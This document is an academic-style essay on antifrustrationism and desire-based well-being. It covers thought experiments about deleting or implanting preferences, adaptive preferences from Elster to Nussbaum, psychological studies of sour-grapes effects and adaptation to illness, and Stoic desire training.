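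The other choice is harder for antifrustrationism. A person either has an existing interest partly unsatisfied, or has it fully satisfied but acquires a new interest that is partly unsatisfied. Suppose Clara is curious to hear an opera, with strength 4. A recording would satisfy half of that interest. A night at the opera house would satisfy all of it, but would also give her a passion for opera of strength 10, and she could afford to satisfy only seven-tenths of that. If frustration equals an interest's strength multiplied by the fraction left unsatisfied, the recording leaves her with a frustration of 2 and the opera house with 3, so antifrustrationism recommends the recording.

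St Jules denies that this overrides Clara's interests. She would have the passion if she went, so she avoids a frustration she would otherwise have had. In the earlier choice, by contrast, nobody who goes without the implant has the enthusiasm the implant would have satisfied.

This answer is only partly convincing. Clara's curiosity exists however she spends the evening, and it is less satisfied under the option antifrustrationism recommends. She could reasonably complain if someone withheld the ticket to spare her a passion she would have been glad to have. On the symmetric view, she should go to the opera house, because that gives her a balance of +8 and the recording gives her 0. Antifrustrationism sometimes requires sacrificing an existing preference to avoid a new frustration, though never to gain a new satisfaction.

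St Jules's argument still rules out one way of justifying what the helper does to Clara. If H had strength 5 or more and the helper left it in place, no implanted desire D, however strong, could make replacing A worthwhile on the frustration score, whereas on the symmetric view a strong enough D always could.

But both of St Jules's choices keep the existing interest whichever option is chosen, so they don't test what happens when someone removes it. St Jules addresses removal in an earlier post in the thread, which argues for the asymmetry between satisfaction and frustration. The post argues that if a preference exists and could have been more satisfied, choosing the less satisfying outcome was irrational, other things being equal. It adds that a preference gives no grounds for calling the choice of an outcome irrational if it doesn't exist in that outcome, so choosing such an outcome is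 always rational, other things being equal.

This reasoning allows the helper to start by deleting H, Clara's wish to be left alone. Deleting A then removes five units of frustration and adds none. The helper doesn't need to compensate Clara with implanted desires, because by then she no longer has a preference against losing A.

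## Which preferences count when preferences themselves change

Removing H and then A lowers Clara's score to 2 only because the sum excludes erased preferences. A theorist could also include Clara's past preferences, counting one as frustrated if what she wanted never comes about.

| What the helper does | *F*, existing preferences only | *F*, erased preferences included |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 | 7 |
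| Fulfils A | 2 | 2 |
| Deletes A, leaves H | 6 | 11 |
| Deletes H, then A | 2 | 11 |

If erased preferences still count, deleting A leaves its 5 points in place and adds 4 for H, whichever preference the helper removes first. If Clara had never had H, deleting A would leave her at 7, where she started. Erasing a wish that already exists would therefore not lower the total, but a cure for addiction still would, because it prevents cravings the addict hasn't had yet.

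Counting erased preferences also makes death a frustration. If only existing preferences matter, painless killing is the most thorough way to delete them, since it removes everything the victim wants at once. If erased preferences matter too, the victim's wish to live stays frustrated after she dies, as do her wishes to finish a book or see a child grow up. Singer's ledger seemed to need some such rule. The rule also distinguishes between the two treatments of Ben. A helper who gets him to want his death gives him a new wish, which his death then satisfies, but his old wish to live remains frustrated.

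The rule explains less about people who want little from the future. The philosopher Alexander Dietz mentions newborn infants, carefree teenagers and heartbroken lovers, who may have no significant desires about their long-term future even though they would benefit greatly from living on. If only past preferences counted, their deaths would involve little frustration.

A more familiar problem concerns preferences that people outgrow. Suppose Clara wanted to be an astronaut when she was six, with strength 8, and lost interest without anyone tampering with her desires. Her score would still be 8 points higher for the rest of her life unless she went into space, even if the work no longer appealed to her. *The Desire Machine* reaches a similar result by asking how a person should judge a prospective change in her desires. If she judges it by the desires she has now, almost any change looks bad,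 including those that come with growing up, because once she stops wanting something she stops trying to get it. If she judges it by the desires she will have afterwards, she should come to want woodworking rather than a trip to Mars, since woodworking is easier to achieve. But then the best desires are those the world already satisfies, and this standard would lead her to enter the desire machine.

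According to Heathwood (2024), in *From the Perspective of Prudence, Is It Just as Reasonable to Change*, Dale Dorsey gives past preferences as much weight as present ones. But Krister Bykvist holds that how well a person is doing at a particular time depends only on what she feels at that time about her life at that time.

Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, answers Bykvist with the example of a woman who owns a watch only when she is young and a ring only when she is old. Her younger self values the watch at +10 and the ring at −5, and her older self values the watch at −3 and the ring at +7. Bykvist's rule gives her 10 in youth and 7 in old age, and leaves out the two negative numbers. Moreno argues that this is right only if they describe how she would feel about owning the ring while young or the watch while old. A young woman who loves grapes, and knows she will stop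 liking them, usually doesn't care whether her older self gets grapes. But if the young woman in the example does mind that her older self will own a ring, the ring leaves one of her attitudes unsatisfied, and Moreno sees no reason to leave that out.

This distinction explains why giving up many childhood ambitions frustrates no preference. If six-year-old Clara wanted to be an astronaut only for as long as the idea appealed to her, losing interest didn't frustrate that desire. Other desires apply even after the person stops having them. A committed pacifist wants never to take up arms, even if she comes to believe in war. If she changes her mind after long thought and enlists, a theory that includes past preferences implies that one of her preferences has been frustrated, although nobody has manipulated her. It also implies that Clara gains nothing directly from giving up on medicine after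 twenty years of rejections, which is hard to believe when the hope has become a burden.

### Benefits that suit the person

Dietz asks what benefits a person. On a *proactive* view, she benefits from gaining a new desire that is satisfied. On a *reactive* view, which Barry held, she benefits only from satisfying desires she already has. A reactive theorist has a simple explanation of what goes wrong when a helper replaces Clara's ambition to attend medical school with a passion for her office job. The new passion doesn't give her anything she already wanted, as medical school would.

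This view gets part of its appeal from the philosopher Connie Rosati's idea that what is good for someone must suit her as she is. A hypnotist, a brain surgeon or a preacher might get a person to care about all sorts of things and then supply them. The person and her goods would then match, but Rosati argues that it would be the wrong kind of match, because somebody has made the person fit the goods.

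However, a desire can matter to someone even if it came about in a bad way. Dietz imagines a hypnotist who makes a woman want a copy of the medieval poem *The Song of Roland*. The hypnosis itself may have done her no good, but now that she wants the book, getting it would seem to make her better off. According to the principle Dietz calls Post-Acquisition Benefit, satisfying a desire that a person already has benefits her.

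A companion principle, Bystander Benefit, covers someone who knows about the hypnosis in advance but can't influence it. If this bystander orders the book today so that it arrives once the woman wants it, the bystander benefits her too, even though she doesn't want it yet. Dietz thinks that people drawn to the reactive view should accept both principles. But both treat satisfying a created desire as a benefit, so they seem to have the unwelcome implication that the hypnotist could benefit her by creating the desire and handing over the book.

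Antifrustrationism meets both tests. The hypnotist creates a debit, and whoever supplies the book cancels it, which benefits the woman but leaves her no better off than before the hypnosis. Dietz still denies that antifrustrationism is in the spirit of the reactive view, because it treats frustration as an evil that people should have less of, whether or not they care about having less, much as the proactive view treats satisfaction as a good that people should have more of regardless of whether they care. Dietz compares antifrustrationism to a negative hedonism on which pain is bad and pleasure has no value.

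The charge seems right. Suppose Clara has no wish about how many of her preferences are frustrated, but she wants to study medicine. On Fehige's ranking, a pill that ended that desire would do as much for her as medical school. An antifrustrationist could reply that wanting something already means caring whether one gets it. But caring about that gives Clara a reason to go to medical school and no reason to take the pill.

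### Five rules for leaving desires out

If satisfying a desire can be a real benefit, a reactive theorist has to say which desires count. Dietz examines five ways to restrict them and finds a serious problem with each.

The simplest rule is to exclude desires with the wrong cause, such as hypnosis or an infomercial. Then neither the hypnosis nor the book benefits the woman. But the book would still not benefit her years later, when she longs to own it, which contradicts Post-Acquisition Benefit. The rule also leaves the proactive view in place for all other desires, since a person would still gain by acquiring as many satisfied desires as possible from acceptable causes. The rule also would not protect Clara from having her ambition deleted, because the deletion creates no new desire whose origin anyone could object to.

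Actualists exclude merely possible desires, so they judge how well off the woman would be in any situation, real or imagined, by the desires she has in the real one. Suppose the hypnotist makes her want the book and then buys it for her. To find out whether the hypnosis helped, an actualist imagines that he had bought the book without hypnotizing her. She would still have had the book that she actually wants, so the hypnosis added nothing. But this implies that giving her a book she had no interest in would have been good for her. Dietz also cites Eden Lin's point that a person could count as well off in an imagined life where she got nothing she wanted in that life, as long as it satisfied her actual desires. And before he acts, the hypnotist can still truthfully say that the woman will benefit if he creates the desire and won't if he doesn't.

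Excluding future desires avoids that last problem. Under this rule, creating the desire and supplying the book doesn't count as a future benefit to the woman before the hypnosis, but having the book does benefit her once she wants it. However, the rule makes it hard to explain why you should save money that you will want later but don't care about now. It also makes self-sacrifice puzzling, because if what is best for you is whatever you now want most, all things considered, you can't knowingly choose something worse for yourself for another person's sake. The rule fails the test of the bystander who orders the book too, since the order no longer counts as a benefit when it is made. Finally, the rule's assessment of a life depends on when the assessment is made, even if all the facts about the life stay the same. Clara's wish to study medicine would count today, but the day after a helper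 deleted it, she would have no ground for regret under the same rule.

If only ideal preferences count, meaning those that survive informed reflection, it matters which version of the person reflects. Reflecting before the hypnosis, the woman has no reason to endorse a wish for *The Song of Roland*, but only because the theory leaves out her future desires, which raises the same problems as before. If her future self may reflect as well, she might think hard about medieval poetry and still want the book, so reflection doesn't reliably remove implanted desires.

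Dietz suggests that a reactive theorist exclude desires that depend on the evaluator's choice. For someone deciding what to do, satisfying a desire counts as a benefit only if the desire will exist whatever that person now does. The hypnotist must therefore disregard the desire while he is deciding whether to create it. The bystander can't affect whether it exists and so may count it, as may the hypnotist once he has created it. This is the only one of the five rules that satisfies both tests and also implies, at the moment of choice, that the hypnotist would not be doing the woman a favour.

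But this rule no longer gives a single answer to how well someone's life is going. Close friends have more influence over a person's desires than strangers do, so the same life could be going well from one's point of view and badly from the other's. From the bystander's point of view, and from the hypnotist's in retrospect, the hypnosis followed by the book does benefit the woman. In advance, the hypnotist should see no benefit to her, yet she should welcome it if she has no control over what happens. Dietz calls this a weird kind of paternalism, and it conflicts with the concern for autonomy that made the reactive view attractive.

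The rule could also backfire when a helper can delete desires. Someone who can erase Clara's ambition decides whether it will exist tomorrow. If that makes the ambition depend on the helper's choice, the helper may disregard whether it is satisfied, and the more power the helper had over Clara's desires, the less reason the helper would have to fulfil them. A theorist could avoid this by saying that the ambition counts because it already exists, whatever happens to it next, but would then have to count a preference even after someone has erased it.

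### Dorsey's restriction on reasons

Dorsey keeps the theory of well-being unchanged and instead limits what people have reason to do. He accepts that gaining new, satisfied desires can make someone better off, but denies that this always gives her a prudential (self-interested) reason to acquire them. He thinks you have a prudential reason to do something only if it would promote what you would desire whether or not you did it. Faith wants to be an astronaut whether or not she takes the pill, so she has a reason to take the tests. She would want to stay a pilot only if she took the pill, so that desire gives her no reason to take it.

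Dorsey avoids much of the trouble with the choice-relative rule, because it isn't odd for reasons to vary between people and times. But he has to accept that prudence can favour the option that leaves a person worse off. He defends this with a variant of Arneson's pill. A man can pursue his dream of Olympic-level sport, with mixed success, or take a pill that makes him want only to be competent at shuffleboard, which he easily will be. Dorsey thinks it would be a terrible tragedy for him to settle for shuffleboard. Dietz agrees that the man shouldn't take the pill, but replies that if taking it would be a tragedy, the natural conclusion is that it would make him worse off. The case then doesn't support the idea that he should turn down a better life.

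Heathwood challenges Dorsey's verdict on Faith by giving her change of mind a different cause. In this version, she would come to prefer staying a pilot if she simply thought about the decision a little longer. Her desire to stay would again depend on what she chose to do, so Dorsey seems committed to saying that she would be making a mistake if she kept thinking.

Heathwood then gives an example without three features that may bias people against Faith's pill: the pill itself, her long-held ambition, and the impression that being an astronaut is the greater achievement. In this example, Riesen has to paint his new house white or grey. He now prefers white, but he would prefer grey if he thought about it longer, and he will be happy with whichever he picks. Dorsey's principle seems to imply that he should choose white at once. Heathwood thinks it doesn't matter what Riesen does, and concludes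 that changing one's desires to fit the world is just as prudent as changing the world to satisfy them.

That conclusion goes further than the case supports. Riesen has held his preference for only a few minutes, and nothing else in his life depends on it. Faith's ambition may be worth protecting partly because of its long history, which Heathwood removes as a distortion.

Heathwood's last case is more damaging to Dorsey. Steven is severely depressed and lives in Fargo, North Dakota, where he will stay. Either of two drugs would cure him completely, but one would make him prefer cold weather and the other would make him prefer warm weather. At present he doesn't care about the weather, or even about whether he will later live in a climate he likes. Clearly he should take the drug that will make him like the cold. But he will have that preference only if he takes the drug, so on Dorsey's principle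 it can't count in the drug's favour. An antifrustrationist can explain why he should take it, because the other drug would leave him with a lasting frustrated wish for warm weather. Protecting existing desires by ignoring the ones a choice would create can therefore give the wrong answer.

### Desires that others cannot replace

In Arneson's example, a contented man can take a pill that would lead him to give up his spouse, friends and career for something that satisfied him more. St Jules thinks taking it would be worse for him if he prefers not to, and distinguishes his refusal from ordinary short-sightedness. Someone who won't save for old age is neglecting wants that she will have whether or not she saves. If the man refuses the pill, he never has the wants it would have given him, so he isn't neglecting them.

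St Jules links this to the Platinum Rule, the principle of treating others as they would have us treat them. It is unclear which of their wishes count when those wishes are about to change. If only their present wishes count, we should ignore even natural changes of mind we can foresee. If the wishes they would have over their lives without our intervention count, we would have no reason to stop a man about to swallow the pill thinking it was a sweet, since he would later be glad he had taken it.

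St Jules favours *preference-affecting* views, which share Barry's neutrality about creating satisfied preferences. Such a view can explain what is wrong with the pill only if it counts the man's abandoned attachments as a loss that no amount of new satisfaction can make up for. St Jules also considers a compromise in which new satisfaction above some threshold could make up for the loss. This would make manipulation harder to justify but still allow it when the gain was large enough, and St Jules rejects it as imposing too much on people.

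Preference-affecting views differ in which preferences they include. If only present preferences count, we again struggle to explain why anyone should save for later. If the only preferences that count are those that will exist whatever we choose, Steven's future taste in weather is irrelevant and gives him no reason to avoid the wrong drug. St Jules prefers to count other preferences too, but not as a reason to create them.

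All versions have some trouble with replacements that seem good, such as when a parent helps a child develop new interests. St Jules replies that a new interest often serves wants the child already has or will have anyway, such as making friends or avoiding boredom. The child may also have been disposed to enjoy it all along, and St Jules is willing to count such dispositions as preferences. This would explain why a parent who steers Ann from pop music towards painting might benefit her. But people are disposed to enjoy a great many things, so the hypnotist could also claim that the woman was always disposed to love *The Song of Roland*.

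Another drawback concerns human extinction. If a preference that never exists gives nobody a reason to create it, the good lives people might live in the distant future give us no direct reason to prevent extinction. St Jules accepts that such views make preventing extinction a lower priority, which many people will consider a reason to reject them.

St Jules also proposes *object views*, which focus on the thing a person wants rather than on whether her want is satisfied. Clara wants to study medicine. If no medical school will take her, she won't study medicine whether or not a helper deletes her ambition, so deleting it does nothing to bring about what she wanted. St Jules similarly argues that medicating grief away does nothing about the death being mourned. The mourner may separately want relief from the pain, and that wish counts too. Object views are the most direct way to deny that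 deleting a desire is as good as fulfilling it, and they apply even if Clara has no preferences about her own preferences.

*Actualism, asymmetry and extinction* (2025) contrasts this view with antifrustrationism through an example of adoption. Bobby's parents are killed, and Alice adopts him and comes to love him. For his sake, she wishes they had survived, even though she would then never have met him. St Jules considers only Alice's concern for Bobby. Since that concern is partly frustrated, antifrustrationism implies that it would have been better on her behalf if the parents had lived, and Alice agrees. But it also implies that it would have been just as good on her behalf if Bobby had died with them, because she would never have come to care about him. Her love for him would never lead her to prefer that. An antifrustrationist can answer that Bobby's own wish to live counts as well.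 But if erased preferences don't count, that wish would also stop counting once he died.

Bykvist's dilemma in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* is awkward for St Jules's position. Suppose you know that you will prefer to be single if you marry, and married if you stay single. St Jules's solution is to choose the option you would object to less. If you would regret marriage with strength 6 and single life with strength 2, you should stay single. Someone minimizing frustration would do the same. St Jules admits that most existing versions of the view have further problems when there are more than two options, including allowing some people to be replaced by others, which the view was meant to rule out.

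Even with two options, the view protects Clara less than it first appears to. In its simplest form, like St Jules's earlier argument for the asymmetry, it judges an outcome only by the preferences that exist in that outcome. It therefore permits a helper to delete her ambition even when medical school is available. By the same reasoning, the man may take Arneson's pill if his old attachments stop counting once he has swallowed it. Deleting Clara's ambition is unacceptable only if the ambition still counts after it is gone. St Jules has intuitions both ways about whether preferences that people no longer hold still count, and leaves the question open.

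## Adaptive preferences: how people come to want less

Clara's wish to study medicine could also disappear without a helper. Suppose medical schools reject her three years in a row, and she thinks about medicine less and less until she no longer minds. Her frustration score has fallen from 7 to 2. H, her wish that nobody interfere with her ambition, is still satisfied, because nobody did. A second-order preference of this kind therefore doesn't protect a desire from fading by itself.

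Elster (2016), in *Sour grapes*, a chapter from a book first published in 1983, made this sort of change a standard problem for utilitarians. Elster starts from the fable of a starving fox who can't reach some ripe grapes and declares them too green to eat. By utilitarian reasoning, keeping the grapes from the fox does not reduce his welfare, since he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he is convinced he won't get them, so his lack of interest is a poor justification for keeping them from him. Elster calls this process adaptive preference formation and the preferences it produces adaptive preferences.

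Suppose a keeper has one bunch of grapes to give to one of two foxes each autumn. One fox still jumps for the grapes. The other has lived behind a fence for years and has stopped wanting them. A keeper who minimizes frustration will give the grapes to the first fox every year. The second fox loses his claim to them because being kept from the grapes ended his desire for them.

In the fable, though, it isn't clear that the fox has lost a desire. He wrongly believes the grapes are sour, but he still likes sweet fruit and would want them if he knew they were ripe. On Fehige's account, which allows for preferences people aren't aware of, he probably still has his preference, and it is still frustrated. Of the two cases, the frustration score certainly falls only for a fox who knows the grapes are sweet and has stopped wanting them.

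Whether anything is wrong with the second fox depends on how much rationality requires. In *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, Mongin (1991) sets out Elster's distinction between a thin theory of rationality, the economist's usual framework of preferences and feasible options, and a broad theory, which also requires the beliefs and preferences themselves to be rational. By the thin theory, a fox who doesn't want grapes and walks away from them is perfectly rational. A critic of adaptive preferences needs the broad theory, or a moral theory that also gives grounds for criticizing preferences.

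### Planning, learning and resignation

Elster attributes the fox's change to a drive, a causal process the fox is unaware of. In character planning, by contrast, a person decides which desires she would like to have and tries to develop them, as the Stoics trained themselves to do. Clara might decide that her ambition is making her miserable, stop reading about medicine and devote herself to something else. Her score would end up at 2, the same as if her ambition had faded without her noticing.

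Elster also noticed that sour grapes usually means thinking less of what is out of reach, while a planner is more likely to cultivate a taste for what she can have. Most people would probably call the planner's method healthier, but learning to love her office job doesn't lower Clara's frustration score unless her wish to study medicine also weakens.

Learning can also end a desire. Suppose Clara spends a summer working on a hospital ward, can't stand it, and no longer wants to be a doctor. Elster separates learning from adaptation by asking whether the preference would change back if the options did. If Clara were offered a place at medical school, she would turn it down, because she still knows she can't stand the work. If she had merely adapted, she might discover that she wanted the place after all. The test isn't perfect, because an adapted preference can become so fixed over time that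 no offer would revive the old one.

A resigned Clara has stopped applying and complaining, but she still wants to study medicine, so her score remains 7. She may look exactly like the Clara whose ambition has gone, since neither applies or talks about medicine. Much of the evidence about adaptive preferences consists of what people say and do, so it is often hard for researchers to tell whether someone has stopped wanting something or has only given up on getting it.

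### The widows of Singur and the brick kiln

The economist Amartya Sen worried about people much worse off than Clara. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985) he discussed a health survey from 1944 in Singur, near Calcutta, the year after the Bengal famine. Among widowers, 48.5 per cent said they were ill or in indifferent health. Among widows the figure was 2.5 per cent, although widows were among the most deprived people in India. Sen concluded that people who have long lived with hardship learn to take pleasure in small mercies and limit their desires to what seems possible. He argued that neither contentment nor the fulfilment of desires is a reliable measure of how badly off such people are, and proposed looking instead at capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be.

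The survey is striking, but respondents were asked about their health, not their wants. A widow who wanted fewer fevers might still have called her health good because she had never known better or thought it improper to complain. If so, the famine and widowhood would have changed what she reported but not what she wanted, and her frustration score would have been no lower.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes Jayamma, a labourer at a brick kiln in southern India. The kiln paid women less than men for heavier work and denied them promotion. Nussbaum reports that Jayamma did not complain or protest, because she knew "that this was how things were and would be." Jayamma also accepted an unfair division of income at home. She strongly defended her bodily integrity, however, and acquiesced only where she saw no prospect of change.

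Nussbaum (2001) concludes in *Adaptive preferences and women's options* that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy. She lists central human capabilities that political principles should secure for everyone, and admits that the list includes things many women have not wanted for themselves. She answers the charge of paternalism partly by arguing that the state should provide each capability and leave its use to the individual. Jayamma would have the chance of promotion without having to take it. But Nussbaum concedes that this doesn't fully answer the charge, because the list relies on an ideal of critical, reasoned choice that many people's lives don't reflect.

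It is unclear whether Jayamma had stopped wanting equal pay. She would presumably have gladly accepted a man's wage if the kiln owner had offered it. People can have desires they aren't thinking about, so she may have wanted equal pay all along. If so, a frustration score would include that unmet desire even if she never complained. Preference theorists can handle more of the deprivation cases this way than their critics tend to allow.

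Antifrustrationists have more trouble if the desire really has gone. A common proposal is to discount adaptive preferences, so that Jayamma's acceptance of her wage no longer counts in the wage's favour. This changes the assessment on the symmetric view, which counts satisfied preferences as good, but not on antifrustrationism, which gives them no value to begin with. To count her situation as bad, antifrustrationists would have to add the wish for equal pay that she would have had in fairer conditions. But she doesn't have that wish, and antifrustrationism was supposed to be about the preferences people do have.

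Another of Nussbaum's cases shows the same difficulty more clearly. In a dry part of Andhra Pradesh, she met village women who were badly malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about this until a government programme encouraged them to think about their situation. They then began to demand water, electricity and a health visitor. Suppose that one of them now wants clean water with strength 8. If the wish is new, the programme has raised her frustration score by 8, and a well would only return it to its earlier level.

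An antifrustrationist can reply that the wish for clean water isn't entirely new. The woman already wanted her children not to fall ill, and she learned from the programme what was making them ill. Clean water matters because it serves that older want, which was frustrated before the programme began. I think this explains most of the case for clean water. A demand for equal standing as a citizen is harder to derive from wants she already had, and Nussbaum holds that something is wrong when a woman doesn't see herself as having that standing.

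### Whether adapted preferences are bad for the person

La Fontaine ends his version of the fable, which Elster quotes at the head of his chapter, by asking whether the fox did better to scorn the grapes than to complain. Some philosophers think he may have, arguing that many adaptive preferences are entirely rational if the person would stand by them on reflection. A dancer who loses interest in performing after a knee injury and comes to care about teaching has adapted to her options, but it would be odd to treat her love of teaching as a sign that something is wrong with her.

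Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, argues that the same adaptive preference can be objectionable for a person when judged from one point in time but not from another. The argument relies on transformative experiences, which change what people care about. At twenty, the dancer might have been horrified by the prospect of no longer wanting to perform, while at forty she may have no complaint about it. A frustration score that includes only existing preferences always reflects the later point of view.

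In *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, Dorsey (2018) argues that philosophers are wrong to focus on adaptation itself. When an adaptive preference is troubling, some other moral or prudential consideration explains why. Comparing Clara and Jayamma helps to show the appeal of this view. Hardly anyone will think Clara has suffered a loss if she stops wishing to be taller because she can't grow, but many people will think something has gone badly wrong if Jayamma stops wanting equal pay because she can't get it. The process could be the same in both cases, so something other than adaptation must explain the difference, and the injustice of the wage is an obvious candidate.

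*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2021) disputes Dorsey's view with a psychological and semantic account of what makes adaptive preferences irrational, though it acknowledges how little philosophers agree on the matter. The example of Clara's height counts against any theory that adaptation is always bad. But when people's options are unjustly narrow, adapting to them could still add to the wrong, for instance by making the victims less likely to object.

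Antifrustrationism implies that Clara's losing the wish to be taller is as good as her growing, which seems plausible. But it also implies that Jayamma's not wanting a higher wage is as good as her getting one. This leaves out the unfairness of the wage, if Dorsey is right, or how she came to accept it, if Elster is right. An antifrustrationist who objects to either will need a principle that isn't about frustration.

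### Experiments on prizes that seem out of reach

Psychologists have tried to produce the fox's reaction in ordinary people. Pedersen (2020), in *Greener grass or sour grapes?*, presents six experiments by Hallgeir Sjåstad, Roy Baumeister and Michael Ent, with 1,304 participants in Norway and the United States. In five of them, the researchers gave people false feedback, good or poor at random, on a practice round of a cognitive test. They told half the participants that they were in the bottom 20 per cent and the other half that they were in the top 20 per cent, according to Scientific American's *Does Failure Make Victory Seem Sweeter?* Everyone then predicted, on a scale from 0 to 10, how happy they would be to finish in the top 10 per cent on the real test.

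Participants who thought they had done badly expected less happiness from a top result. They also tended to say the test had little bearing on who they were or on their future success. Then the researchers gave everyone a top score, and the two groups were equally happy. The main exceptions were people with high achievement motivation, who, after a poor start, correctly predicted that a big improvement would please them. Two preregistered replications found the same effect.

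According to Scientific American, the happiness at the end suggests that participants knew deep down that the test mattered. On that reading, they still wanted to do well and only stopped admitting it, so their frustration scores didn't fall. But the result also fits a desire that faded when success looked unlikely and returned when they succeeded, as Elster's reversal test would predict. Or they may simply have been pleasantly surprised. Predicted happiness is also an indirect measure of wanting, since people can want something very much without expecting it to make them happier.

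Kay, Jimenez and Jost came closer to measuring the desire itself in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (2002). In the week before the 2000 American presidential election, they surveyed 288 people at San Francisco airport, a shopping mall and Stanford University. Each survey contained a forecast attributed to a group of experts. The forecasts ranged from a 51–43 win for Al Gore to a 51–43 win for George W. Bush. Respondents then rated, from 1 to 9, how desirable each man's presidency would be for them.

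Each candidate became more desirable as his victory seemed more likely. Republicans warmed to Gore when he was ahead, and Democrats cooled on him when he was behind. The Democrats' warming to Bush was weaker and only marginally significant. People without a party showed no reliable shift, which suggests the effect depends on caring about the outcome. The effect was also small. The published statistics imply a partial eta squared (roughly, the share of variation a factor explains once the others are set aside) of about 0.04 for the forecast's effect on ratings of Bush and 0.06 for Gore. The figure for party was about 0.4.

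A second study asked 203 Stanford students to rate a possible change in tuition fees on a 15-point scale. The change was an increase or a decrease, large or small, with a likelihood of 20, 50 or 80 per cent. Students judged a large increase less undesirable when it was more likely, and a large decrease less desirable when it was less likely. Likelihood had no such effect on ratings of small changes. The interaction between likelihood and size corresponds to a partial eta squared of about 0.06. Students still greatly preferred paying less to paying more, whatever the likelihood.

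These studies give some evidence that a preference can weaken before the outcome is known, which would slightly lower the frustration score of anyone whose side loses. But a single questionnaire rating can't show whether the change would last beyond election day.

### Letting goals go

Research on goal disengagement, psychologists' term for giving up an unattainable goal, covers longer periods and more serious disappointments. *A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes* (2025) combines 235 studies of how people adjust their goals when they run into difficulties. People who disengaged more readily had slightly less stress, anxiety, depression and other ill-being (*r* = −0.12, from 123 effect sizes). This correlation accounts for less than 2 per cent of the variation in ill-being between people. Disengagement was not significantly related to well-being, such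 as life satisfaction or positive mood (*r* = −0.03).

Taking up a new goal was more strongly associated with well-being (*r* = 0.26) and was also associated with lower ill-being (*r* = −0.21). An earlier meta-analysis of 7,241 participants found a similar contrast. It also found that disengagement was associated with fewer depressive symptoms in general (*r* = −0.11) but slightly more in samples at risk of depression (*r* = 0.08), so advice to let go may not suit everyone.

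The studies measured mood and satisfaction with life, which aren't the same as having one's preferences satisfied. And a new goal may have helped because it served wants people already had, as St Jules says of children's new interests. So even if disengagement is treated as deleting a desire and the new goal as replacing it, the studies don't show that the symmetric view is right to give extra credit for new satisfied desires.

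Those who disengaged may also still have wanted what they gave up. About two thirds of the disengagement effects came from a questionnaire on which people describe how easily they reduce their effort and commitment when they can't reach a goal. People can stop trying while remaining attached to the goal, and the theories behind this research predict that they will feel worse for it. Clara in her resigned state might score high on reduced effort without being any less frustrated. The review rates the evidence as low to moderate in quality because many studies measured everything at one time, results varied widely and publication bias was likely. However, the link between disengagement and lower ill-being was the same size in an analysis restricted to longitudinal and experimental studies.

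### Adapting to illness and disability

People with serious illnesses often report being much happier than healthy people expect, and this seems to reflect more than a different use of the rating scale. Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues, in *Are They Really That Happy?*, tested whether a patient's "7 out of 10" stands for less happiness than a healthy person's, and ruled this out as the explanation of their patients' ratings. Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, sampled people's moods from moment to moment and found no evidence that dialysis patients were less happy than healthy people.

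Adaptation has limits, and patients can overestimate it. Edelaar-Peeters and Stiggelbout (2013), in *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?*, followed 44 people with spinal cord injuries. Early in rehabilitation, the patients predicted, on average, that their quality of life after discharge would be 0.76 on a scale where 1 is best, but they later rated it at 0.65. Peeters, Smith and colleagues (2012) likewise found that people with new disabilities expected their well-being to improve markedly but later reported little improvement.

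*Happily Hopeless*, a study by Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues, bears directly on Elster's idea that closing off an option changes people. It followed 71 patients who had just had a colostomy or ileostomy, operations that divert the bowel to an opening in the abdomen. The opening was permanent for 30 patients and potentially reversible for 41. Over six months, the permanent group's life satisfaction rose from 4.06 to 4.52 on a 7-point scale (*d* = 0.32, where *d* is the change in standard deviations), and their quality-of-life rating rose from 5.57 to 6.89 on a 0-to-10 scale (*d* = 0.62). The patients who could hope for a reversal showed no improvement.

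Only 33 patients contributed usable data at both the start and the end, and the researchers couldn't assign people to the two groups at random. Still, the pattern fits the idea that hope keeps a desire alive and losing hope lets it fade. But the study measured satisfaction, so the permanent patients may have felt better while wanting normal bowel function back as much as ever. The questionnaire item most relevant to that possibility asks whether respondents would change nothing if they could live their lives over. The researchers dropped it because they feared that people with a new disability would interpret it differently.

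Loewenstein and Ubel (2008), in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, report more direct evidence about the desire. Researchers asked colostomy patients how much time they would give up, if they had ten years left to live, to spend the rest with normal bowel function. The median answer was 18 months, or 15 per cent of their remaining lives. The patients' moods had returned close to normal, but they still strongly preferred to be rid of the condition.

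Loewenstein and Ubel use such results to argue against policies that aim only at happiness, under which a rise in paraplegia might count as no loss. A frustration score avoids that mistake because it includes the patients' unmet wish, however cheerful they are. Their improved spirits lower the score only to the extent that they also wanted not to be miserable.

Some evidence suggests that the wish itself weakens. Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006), in *Misremembering Colostomies?*, surveyed 195 people who had received colostomies, 100 of whom had since had them reversed. The former patients rated life with a colostomy lower than the current patients did. Perhaps people mind the condition less while they have it and more once they are free of it. But, as the title suggests, former patients may instead remember the condition as worse than it was.

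## The Stoic method of wanting only what one controls

The colostomy patients recovered their spirits without trying to, and many still badly wanted normal bowel function back. Stoic philosophers deliberately tried to change their desires. They thought a person could train herself until losing her health, money or position no longer counted as a misfortune. Elster modeled character planning on this training.

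The fullest record of this method comes from Epictetus, who was a slave in Rome before he ran a school at Nicopolis in north-west Greece. His student Arrian wrote up his teaching as the *Discourses* around 108 CE, and the *Handbook* is an abridgement of that work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epictetus* warns that the *Handbook* sometimes gives a misleading impression of his reasons, so it helps to read the two together.

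### Sorting, judging and withholding assent

Epictetus begins *The Handbook* by dividing things into those in our power, such as opinion, impulse, desire and aversion, and those that are not, such as the body, property, reputation and public office. People can look after their health but can't guarantee it, so health belongs in the second group.

Anyone who desires something outside their control may fail to get it. In Book III of the *Discourses*, Epictetus claims that grief, envy and similar disturbances arise only when people fail to get what they desire or encounter what they want to avoid. Someone who desired only what was in their control would never be disturbed in this way.

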